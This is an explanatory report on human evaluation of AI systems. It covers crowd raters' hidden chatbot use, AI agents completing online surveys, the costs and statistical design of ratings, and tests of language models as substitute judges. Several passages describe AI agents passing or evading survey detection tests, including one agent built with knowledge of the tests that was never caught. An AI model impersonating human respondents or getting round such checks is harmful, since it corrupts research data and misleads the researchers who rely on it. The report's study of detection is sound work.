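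For human evaluation, the kinds of answers raters had help with matter as much as the number of assisted submissions. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, and 55% involved a subjective or personal answer, such as a preference or an evaluation. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the worker's chat included instructions that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. A high approval rate is therefore very weak evidence that someone works unaided.

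The 1% could be too low. More than three-quarters of the 408 workers also used another AI service at least monthly, and Sehgal and colleagues had no records of that use. The total also includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, where they had less opportunity to get help. The 1% could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably get more help from it than other workers do.

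The workers were also volunteers. Of 2,884 people who qualified, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. People with something to hide had a reason to refuse, but donors gave their chat histories months before they were asked for their Prolific records, so few could have foreseen the comparison. The AI model's labels were also imperfect, agreeing with the lead researcher's on 88 of 100 submissions (a kappa of 0.76).

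A separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers shows why asking people is unreliable. When asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Other workers were given a list of statements and reported how many were true of them, without saying which. Some lists included a statement about using AI for a study, and comparing the average counts with and without it gave an estimate of 14%. But about 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it for a study, as in the donated records, the share for the whole sample would be at least 43%. The gap may be partly because the donors were experienced workers who had had many opportunities to use AI in studies, but forgetting and reluctance to admit it probably contributed too.

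If 1% of submissions are assisted, a study with three raters has about a 3% chance of including one, which would then make up a third of its ratings. A study with 300 raters would typically include about three, too few to change most results. But the 1% is an average across every kind of study on the platform. Raters got help more often in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate may be higher in a demanding evaluation of AI answers.

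### Differences between platforms

Some of the largest estimates of AI use come from Mechanical Turk. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 participants there and on Prolific about privacy and drones. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text, and counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one open-ended answer. They couldn't confirm which answers came from AI, and they counted a person who only had their grammar corrected the same as one who pasted a whole answer.

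In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found them almost only on Mechanical Turk. The agents' responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help.

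Prolific funded the study and built its main detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that outsiders can't check the detector. The 125 surveys also came from just five AI systems, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch agents of other designs.

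*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Prolific. The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. More than 16% failed some of the tests, which would have produced many false alarms online. The researchers kept the five tests that worked best and used them on seven platforms. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five.

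| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People with an open-ended answer apparently written with AI | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses apparently from agents | At most 1% on every platform except Mechanical Turk | 11% to 16% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |

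The percentages measure different things, but all three studies that cover Mechanical Turk found it much worse than the alternatives. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Prolific's 6% was not significantly different from the 2.4% for people tested in person.

Failing one of those tests doesn't prove that an agent took the survey, because a person at home who pastes in an answer can fail too. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) says the study documents that agents are already corrupting surveys, which is more than the tests can establish. The tests could also miss a very good agent. One whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but each run cost $6.23 and a participant earned $1, so such fraud is unprofitable until agents become cheaper.

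Researchers have previously blamed software for poor answers that came from careless people. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in their sample came from humans. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes later papers that attribute most of the poor answers to people.

### OpenAI's own raters

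Raters who work for AI companies face different rules and penalties from people on a survey panel. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, where people rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, a company that hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

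According to an internal document, the people who check contractors' work should not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead. Judging the pattern makes sense for long texts, since the frequent ChatGPT users studied by Russell and colleagues were very good at recognising AI-written articles. It is much less useful for short comments and can't be applied to a rating from 1 to 5, which contains no writing.

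A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices pull a 60–40 preference towards 50–50 and lower agreement between raters. Cox's report rests on a few anonymous sources and some internal documents, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. The number of dismissals wouldn't show this either, because it leaves out everyone who wasn't caught.

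### Safeguards and the people they exclude

If AI respondents pass nearly every attention check, the respondents who fail are mostly human. Some are careless, but others are tired or distracted, or find the language difficult. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, warned in a 2026 research brief that overly strict exclusion rules could remove groups prone to lapses of attention and bias the results. This is a particular problem for evaluations of consumer chatbots, because many chatbot users also skim what they read.

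Typing records worked better than any other test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. No one who took part in person failed the typing test, compared with 37% of participants on Mechanical Turk. But typing records can't show who chose a rating, and they might wrongly exclude someone who dictates answers. Xu and Malkin found lower data quality on Mechanical Turk when they blocked copy and paste.

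Asking raters not to use AI does not exclude those who use it anyway. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to. But fewer than 10% appeared to use it without the request, so a group of 50 is too small to show that the request worked. According to Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model even after being asked not to.

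Identity checks make it harder to run false accounts, but they don't stop a real person from using a chatbot to answer. In an open letter in May 2026, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, described "bank-grade ID verification" and a promise to refund twice the cost of any response from a detected AI agent. According to *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, a paper from Verasight, that company sets stricter conditions. Its panel members must have a phone number from a major American carrier, match public records such as voter registration or car ownership, and consistently answer from the place where they registered. Recent immigrants, people who move often and people who neither vote nor drive will find these conditions harder to meet.

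Westwood also suggests recruiting from lists of addresses or voters, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. An address list can reach people who would never join a panel, so this safeguard could make a sample more representative, though a voter list leaves out everyone who isn't registered.

A few people cause most of the problem, so vetting workers across many studies is a suitable remedy. Without the 21 heaviest users in the donated records, the share of assisted submissions would have been 0.40% instead of 1.00%. However, Sehgal and colleagues identified those 21 in hindsight, and a platform would have to find them in advance. Approval rates won't identify them, since Xu and Malkin accepted only workers with rates above 98% and still suspected most of those on Mechanical Turk.

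*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) proposes recruiting broadly for a baseline study, then inviting only the people who gave good data back for the main study. The final sample will probably be more patient and conscientious than the public. But the baseline study records who was left out, so researchers can check whether those people were older, less educated or harsher in their ratings.

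Supervised sessions offer the strongest protection. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video calls in which participants answer aloud, but warn about privacy and the staff time required. People who lack a camera or a private room, can't keep an appointment or don't want to be recorded won't take part, and others may be less frank in front of an observer.

A team that can't supervise everyone could randomly assign a small share of its raters to supervised sessions and have them judge the same items as the rest. A clear difference between the groups would suggest that working unsupervised had changed the ratings, provided few people dropped out after learning someone would watch them.

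## What ratings cost and how many are needed

Supervised sessions and identity checks make each rating more expensive, so a team with a fixed budget can buy fewer ratings. The price depends mainly on who gives the rating and how long it takes. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI tools help people use slang in a foreign language. They recruited participants through Prolific. Learners got $6 for a task expected to take half an hour, and the 234 who passed two attention checks got another $2. Each of 144 native English speakers got $6 for rating 26 of the learners' messages. Including Prolific's fees, the study spent $2,400 on learners and $1,411 on raters.

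The second total also covers 16 people who rated messages by native speakers. Together the raters made 4,032 judgments, at about 35 cents per judgment, and answered five questions in each. The learners took 49 minutes on average, so they earned about $7.35 an hour, or $9.80 with the bonus, instead of the planned $12. A short pilot would have shown that the task was too long for the pay.

The 234 learners were 96.3% of the participants, which implies that 243 people took part. If all 243 got the $6, participants received $1,926 in total, and fees added about a quarter. For PRISM's census-matched samples, Prolific required at least 300 people per country. With that minimum, a half-hour study in one country at $12 an hour would cost at least $1,800 before fees.

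Other groups cost more, such as the raters for Community Alignment ($28 to $90 an hour) and METR's developers ($150, later $50).

### Two budgets for 1,000 ratings

A crowd worker who earns $12 an hour and needs 90 seconds per rating costs 30 cents per rating. An expert who charges $100 an hour and needs an hour to compare two pieces of work costs $100 per comparison, more than 300 times as much. Neither figure includes paid work that the team can't use.

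| | Crowd ratings | Expert comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 usable ratings | $300 | $100,000 |
| Replacing discarded work | $53 | $17,600 |
| Instructions or screening | $47 | $25,000 |
| Total before fees | $400 | $142,600 |

Both budgets assume the team discards 15% of the ratings, the share of raters that DICES removed in quality checks. The crowd budget covers 47 people, each of whom spends five minutes on instructions and then rates 25 items. With fees of 25% also included, the crowd study costs $500 instead of $300. The expert budget assumes the team needs 50 experts, accepts one applicant in ten, and pays every applicant for a half-hour test. OpenAI was at least that selective when it chose experts to write tasks for GDPval.

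Ethics review mainly adds staff time and delay rather than participant fees. Ki and colleagues needed approval from their university's ethics board for both tasks, and consent from every participant. A team that changes its questions after a pilot may have to seek the board's approval again.

The same $100 an hour gives a rough price for published expert studies. In *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), 18 researchers assessed AI feedback on their own research ideas. They completed 46 assessments at about an hour each, which would cost about $4,600. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons, at over an hour each, would cost about $200,000 for each model.

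### Scales, choices and the price of a result

The way raters answer also affects the price. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge eight texts by four language models, with five people using each of four methods. They timed the raters, estimated how many a properly powered study would need, and calculated each method's cost at €12 an hour.

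| Method | Minutes per person | People needed to compare four models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Choose the best and worst of four | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Agree or disagree that a text has a quality | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Choose between two texts | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Scoring looks more than 20 times cheaper than pairwise comparison, but most of that gap comes from the number of people each method needs. Popp and colleagues estimated that number from the answers of five people per method, which is far too few to be reliable. The difference in time is more believable, since eight texts make 28 pairs to compare. The costs also leave out the staff who sat with the participants and explained the task, which many found confusing.

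In a larger experiment, the most efficient rating method depended on what raters were judging. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had crowd workers judge summaries by four systems and by people, with 60 raters for each task and method. Some raters scored each summary from 1 to 7, and others ranked five summaries of the same article. Ranking gave reliable results in less time for coherence, but scoring was more efficient for repetition, because most summaries had none and the raters who ranked them had to invent an order.

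### How precision depends on items and raters

More ratings make an average more precise, but the gain depends on whether they come from new items, new raters or both. Suppose R raters each score all N of a system's answers. The variance of the system's mean score is:

variance = item variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N × R)

The item variance measures how much the answers differ in quality, and the rater variance measures how much raters differ in generosity. The residual covers everything else, including one rater's dislike of one answer. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the one that unlimited items and raters would give.

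Suppose the variance is 0.3 between items, 0.2 between raters and 0.5 residual. If three raters each rate the same 100 items, the variance of the mean rating is 0.3/100 + 0.2/3 + 0.5/300 = 0.071, so the standard error is 0.27. Nearly all of that variance comes from having only three raters.

| Items | Raters | Who rates what | Standard error from 300 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | Everyone rates everything | 0.27 |
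| 10 | 30 | Everyone rates everything | 0.20 |
| 20 | 15 | Everyone rates everything | 0.17 |
| 300 | 30 | Each person rates 10 different items | 0.10 |

The bottom row has only one rating per item (K = 1) but 30 raters. A paper that reports only "three ratings per item" hasn't described its design, because three people may have rated everything or 300 people may each have rated one item. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries, published from 2017 to 2019, and found that only 26 described the design in full.

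Many raters can produce a reliable average even when they agree poorly on single items. Steen and Markert collected coherence scores with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22. But when they split the data into halves that shared no raters or articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96.

### When each rater judges both systems

The difference between two systems' average scores can be more precise than either average. If each rater scores both systems, someone who adds half a point to every score raises both averages equally, and the difference stays the same. The difference can still vary because raters may differ in how much they prefer one system, and a system may do better on some questions than on others.

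Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much it helps to have one rater score every system's version of a document. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from 13 professional translators, with three translators for each document, and drew thousands of small simulated studies from the data. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference between two systems in the first study went in the same direction in the second. For English-to-German translation, giving one rater all the versions of a document roughly doubled the chance of a stable result, compared with assigning translations to raters at random.

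The team that put 50 questions to chatbots A and B had the same three people score all 100 answers, so differences in the raters' leniency cancel out when the chatbots are compared. Suppose that A's lead varies between questions with a variance of 0.3 and between raters with a variance of 0.05. The residual variance is 0.5 for one score and 1.0 for the difference between two. The standard error of A's lead is then the square root of 0.3/50 + 0.05/3 + 1.0/150, or 0.17. The observed lead of 0.3 is 1.75 standard errors, below the 1.96 required by the usual 5% test.

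The team could have collected the same 300 ratings from 30 raters on 150 questions, with each rater scoring both answers to five questions. That reduces the standard error to 0.10. If A's true lead is 0.3, the chance of detecting it rises from about 42% to about 84%. At 90 seconds per rating and $12 an hour, the ratings cost $90 under either plan. Five minutes of instructions cost $3 for three raters and $30 for 30, so the 30-rater plan costs $27 more.

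With three raters, the team may also conclude that one chatbot is better when neither is. A common analysis averages the three scores for each answer and then runs a t-test across the 50 questions. This test doesn't account for the possibility that these three people happen to prefer A, so its standard error would be about 0.11 instead of 0.17. If the chatbots were equally good, the test would show a significant difference about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

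The error can be larger with real ratings. Steen and Markert used their data to simulate equally good systems, with three raters who each judged all 100 documents. Standard tests wrongly found a significant difference in about 40% of the trials. One remedy is a multilevel (or mixed-effects) model with terms for both raters and documents. Moussa and colleagues used a multilevel model because some of their 18 experts submitted several ideas. The other remedy is to give each group of raters its own batch of documents, average the scores within each batch, and treat each batch as one observation.

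### Small differences and the lesson from summaries

Research on summaries showed early on that the required sample grows quickly as systems get closer in quality. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke human-written summaries into single facts and asked crowd workers which of them each system's summary contained. This question is more precise than "how good is the summary?", and agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) reached about 0.75, compared with 0.49 and 0.66 in two earlier collections. But it also measures less, because a summary can contain the right facts and still read badly.

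Even with these clearer judgements, small studies had little statistical power. Liu and colleagues grouped pairs of systems by their gap in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference summary's words that a system's summary also contains. For systems one to two points apart, power was about 20% with 100 documents and 50% with 500. By the usual formula, reaching 80% would take roughly 1,000 documents. Recent studies typically used 50 to 100, enough to detect only gaps of more than five points.

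The required number of ratings grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. To detect a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the team with the two chatbots would need 1,350 questions, 270 raters and 2,700 ratings, nine times as many of each. The cost would rise from $120 to $1,080 before fees, which is still affordable with crowd workers. If each rating took an expert an hour at $100, the cost would rise from $30,000 to $270,000.

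### The simulation in *Forest vs Tree*

Some evaluations ask whether a model judges items as people do, for example whether a safety filter labels conversations as the public would. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a budget of N × K human ratings for this purpose. They point out that the custom of collecting three to five labels per item comes from research on training data, not from research on evaluation. Since nobody has hundreds of ratings for thousands of items, they simulated them:

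1. They estimated from a real dataset how often people choose each label and how much this varies between items. They did this for five sets of labels, including DICES and D3CODE.
2. For each of N imaginary items, they drew the probability of each label and then K human ratings.
3. They gave model A the same probabilities as the people, which makes it an ideal model, and drew K answers from it.
4. They gave model B a mixture of those probabilities and random noise, usually with 30% noise in the main results, and drew K answers from it too.
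5. They scored both models against the human ratings and repeated the process 1,000 times. They compared the results with those of a second simulation in which A and B did not differ.
6. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest budget at which the p-value fell to 0.05 or below.

The best K depends on how step 5 scores the models. Suppose people call a conversation safe, unsure or unsafe with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and model A has the same probabilities. If the noise for this item leans towards "unsafe", model B's might be 48%, 10% and 42%. With many answers from each, the majority label is usually "safe" for the people and both models, so a score based on majority votes barely separates A from B. Total variation, a score that adds up the gaps between the people's percentages and the model's, gives model B an error of 0.12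 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.24. More raters per item make those percentages more precise.

| Ratings used in the simulation | Smallest budget, majority-vote accuracy | Smallest budget, total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
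| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure. Pandita and colleagues add that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 ratings per item. This is true for total variation, but across all four measures and five sets of labels it holds in only 13 of 20 cases, and accuracy usually did best with one or two ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, likewise recommends more items for checking a model against the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. Its general statement that one to five raters are often too few fits the second purpose better than the first.

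The small budgets also rely on very few items. With K = 80, 500 ratings cover about six conversations, and the other total-variation budgets in the table cover between one and eight items. So few items are enough in the simulation because the same proportion of noise affects model B on every item. A real safety filter may handle insults well and medical advice poorly, and a sample of six conversations could easily include no medical advice.

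The number of ratings needed per item also depends on the choice of statistic. For total variation, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item, but p-values were lowest with 40 or more. Pandita and colleagues did not collect new ratings to check the recommendations, because their laboratory could not afford it.

### Why other simulations ask for far more

A related study by the same four researchers, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), reached a much less encouraging figure. They used ratings of toxic and offensive posts to simulate numerical scores instead of labels, and measured each model's average distance from the human mean. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. They say evaluations rarely reach 25,000 to 50,000 ratings, which would cost $7,500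 to $15,000 before fees at 30 cents each.

Much of the conflict comes from the size of the difference between the models. Homan and colleagues made model B worse by 0.05 or 0.1, while the 1,000-rating result used a difference of 0.3. Under the inverse-square rule, detecting a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.3 takes nine times as many ratings, or 9,000, and detecting 0.05 takes 36 times as many, or 36,000. This comparison is rough because the two studies add noise in different ways, but it explains why both figures can be right.

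Both simulations treat every rating as coming from a different person. In practice, one strict rater may lower the scores of dozens of items. With the variances used earlier, a fifth of the variation comes from differences between raters. Twenty ratings from one person then carry as much information about the average as about four ratings from different people, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) is about 4.2.

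*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the data on toxic comments, a single small group had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those batches together, the smallest sufficient number of ratings rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures, including accuracy, and doubled to 1,000 on three others. The researchers tried only a few totals, none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase on the four measures could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

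For DICES at 30% noise, tracking who the raters were mostly raised the p-values without changing the number of ratings needed. At 20% noise, 25,000 ratings were enough to show a difference in accuracy when the simulation ignored who the raters were, but even 50,000 were not enough when it tracked them.

These results also weaken the rule that measuring accuracy requires more items rather than more ratings per item. One rating per item was again best for accuracy on the toxic comments, but 40 were best on DICES and 100 on D3CODE. The new simulation changes some of model B's answers at random instead of mixing probabilities, so the best K seems to depend on what kind of mistakes a model makes. A team that knows little about those mistakes can't safely take K from either paper.

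### More items or more raters

When the aim is to rank systems by average quality, the evidence favours one rating per item. Riley and colleagues found that, at every budget they tried, simulated studies gave more stable rankings when one translator judged each document than when two translators judged each of half as many documents. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgements by crowd workers, studies with one rating per summary had more statistical power than studies with repeated ratings. These results agree with the variance formula, provided the ratings come from enough different people.

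In the translation study, Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per item, so they could not test whether 10 or 50 would help. Their raters were also trained professionals, and untrained people might vary more.

| What the team wants to know | Where to spend the next rating |
|---|---|
| Which of two systems people rate higher on average | A new item, from a new rater if possible, who judges both systems |
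| Whether a model's labels match the majority's | Usually a new item, but simulations disagree |
| Whether a model reproduces the range of opinion | More raters for the same items, often dozens |
| Whether one particular answer is acceptable | More raters for that answer |

The simulations by Pandita, Homan and their colleagues belong mainly to the middle two rows. Homan and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used for ratings of generated text, but they don't test this. A team asking people which chatbot writes better answers should therefore not adopt "more than ten raters per item" as a rule. Scoring a single item still requires many raters, whatever the study's design. Riley and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation that put the minimum at 15 ratings per item.

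Before choosing N and K, a team has to decide how small a difference it needs to detect. Ki and colleagues assumed a medium effect by the usual convention, and calculated that five groups would need 196 people in total for 80% power. That is a reasonable starting point, but a particular tool's effect may be larger or smaller. A pilot in which 20 people each rate the same 20 items costs about $120 at crowd rates before fees, and gives a first estimate of all three variances in the formula. Having the raters score both systems doubles the price, but also shows how much their preferences between the systems vary.

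## Tests of AI models as substitutes for human raters

An AI model used as a judge can pick the better of two answers or score one answer at a time. Its main attraction is its low price. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 judgements by GPT-4 at about $4,000, or 4 cents each. At 30 cents per crowd rating and $100 per expert comparison, the same number would cost $30,000 from crowd workers and $10 million from experts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tried model judges because human preferences are costly and laborious to collect. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives speed as another reason, since human ratings are too slow for evaluations that run continuously while a company trains a model.

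Model judges can be biased and inconsistent. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested them for 12 biases, such as favouring longer answers. On its overall bias score, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.2 and three later models scored between 10.2 and 12.3. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges often gave inconsistent scores when run again. Even so, most teams either treat a judge's ratings as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

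### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check how well the model's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label does.
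2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. The researchers use 0.1 for a crowd worker, 0.15 for a skilled rater and 0.2 for an expert.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
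5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the other raters better than the absent person does 20 times, worse 25 times, and equally well 55 times. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 75% and the person's is 80%. If the person is an expert, the model's share has to exceed 60%, and its 15-point margin is significant (p = 0.01). If the person is a crowd worker, it has to exceed 70%, and the 5-point margin isn't significant (p = 0.23). The same ratings would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. That makes sense financially, but passing the test doesn't mean that the model is as good as an expert.

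Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two included images that only four of the models could process. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no examples.

| Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | Crowd | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd | 5 of 6 |
| How climate articles frame their subject | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
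| Features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Expert | 2 of 6 |
| How two words are related | Crowd | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Expert | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Expert | 0 of 6 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. When the researchers added four rated examples to the prompt, two models passed on summaries, leaving chatbot conversations as the only task no model ever passed. That task is also the closest to a typical comparison of AI tools. But its dataset had only 120 items and about two raters per item, so leaving one rater out usually left only one other to match, and the failure may be due as much to the data as to the models.

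Results also varied within a task. For the skin lesions, every model passed the test for colour, but the models performed poorly on shape. Validating a model as a judge of one quality therefore doesn't show that it can judge another.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, adapts the test to datasets in which different people rated different items. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. The model passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%. If alpha among the people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed group needs an alpha of at least 0.56.

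The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people had an alpha of 0.90 and adding the best model lowered it to 0.61. One image dataset had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

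The test is least useful when human raters agree little. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the human raters' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

### When more than one answer is defensible

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a proof that, for labels, the ideal judge under its rules always gives the majority's answer. Such a judge gets full marks even when the raters split 60 to 40. The usual way of validating a judge, counting how often it matches the majority label, also ignores how divided the raters were. The resulting percentage is hard to interpret too. If every item splits people 60 to 40, a randomly chosen person matches the majority only 60% of the time, so a judge that matches it 75% of the time does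 better than that person would.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, identify a further problem. Some raters think more than one answer is reasonable, but the form makes them choose one. Suppose 30% of people find a comment toxic, 40% don't, and 30% think either answer is reasonable. If everyone in the last group chooses "not toxic", 30% of the ratings say "toxic". If the form lets people tick every answer they find reasonable, 60% tick "toxic". A filter that removes comments when at least 50% of raters call them toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

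When human raters find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but must pick one, a judge model that also finds both reasonable can look wrong because it breaks the tie differently. Another judge may look right only because it breaks ties as people do. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments, and found that the judge chosen by standard validation could perform up to 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The experiment covered only toxicity in one dataset, so the loss may differ on other tasks. At little cost, a team can let raters tick all the answers they find reasonable, or add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it, and then compare the judge with the whole distribution of human answers.

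### The human equivalent of 32 models

If each model has its own quirks, averaging many models might cancel them out. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on three sets of 1,000 items, each item labelled by 100 people. In two of the sets, MNLI-m and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

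For each item, Li and colleagues compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did. They squared the differences, added them up and averaged the totals over all items to get the panel's error. A small random group of people would also differ from the true shares, and its expected error halves when the group doubles in size. The panel's human equivalent is the number of people whose expected error equals the panel's. On MNLI-m, the expected error is 0.45 for one person, 0.23 for two and 0.15 for three. The 32 models had an error of 0.20, equivalent to about 2.3 people.

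| Measure | MNLI-m | SNLI | αNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same error in label shares | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| People with equally varied errors | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Independent votes, counting answers as right or wrong | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The last column comes from a separate check with a different panel of 32 models. The second row defines the human equivalent differently, by how many different directions the models' errors take. Its numbers are higher because it ignores the size of the errors, so a panel can be varied and still be far from what people think. The first row is the relevant one for reproducing the range of human opinion.

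Adding models to the panel helps very little. Going from 32 to 64 models would add the equivalent of about 0.1 of a human rater at most, if the new models resembled the existing ones. On the three language tasks, the models shared between a third and just under half of the variation in their errors, and averaging can't remove shared errors.

Choosing a panel's models carefully works better than adding more models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The best swaps made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy but made different mistakes from the rest. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the gain in accuracy may be luck.

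### Why models can agree and still be wrong

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) asked two human raters and five models to judge 90 research questions in astronomy. The raters read summaries of later papers and decided whether the papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without settling it, or not covered it.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
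|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| The professional human rater and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |

If Mao had checked the models only against each other, they would have looked reliable, but high agreement can be a sign of shared errors. Models that learned from similar text have plenty of opportunity to make the same errors. Suppose two judges are each right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the items. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on all 100 and are still right on only 70. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed largely because both rarely called a question answered. GPT-4o did so for two of the 90 questions and GPT-4 Turbo for four, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1.

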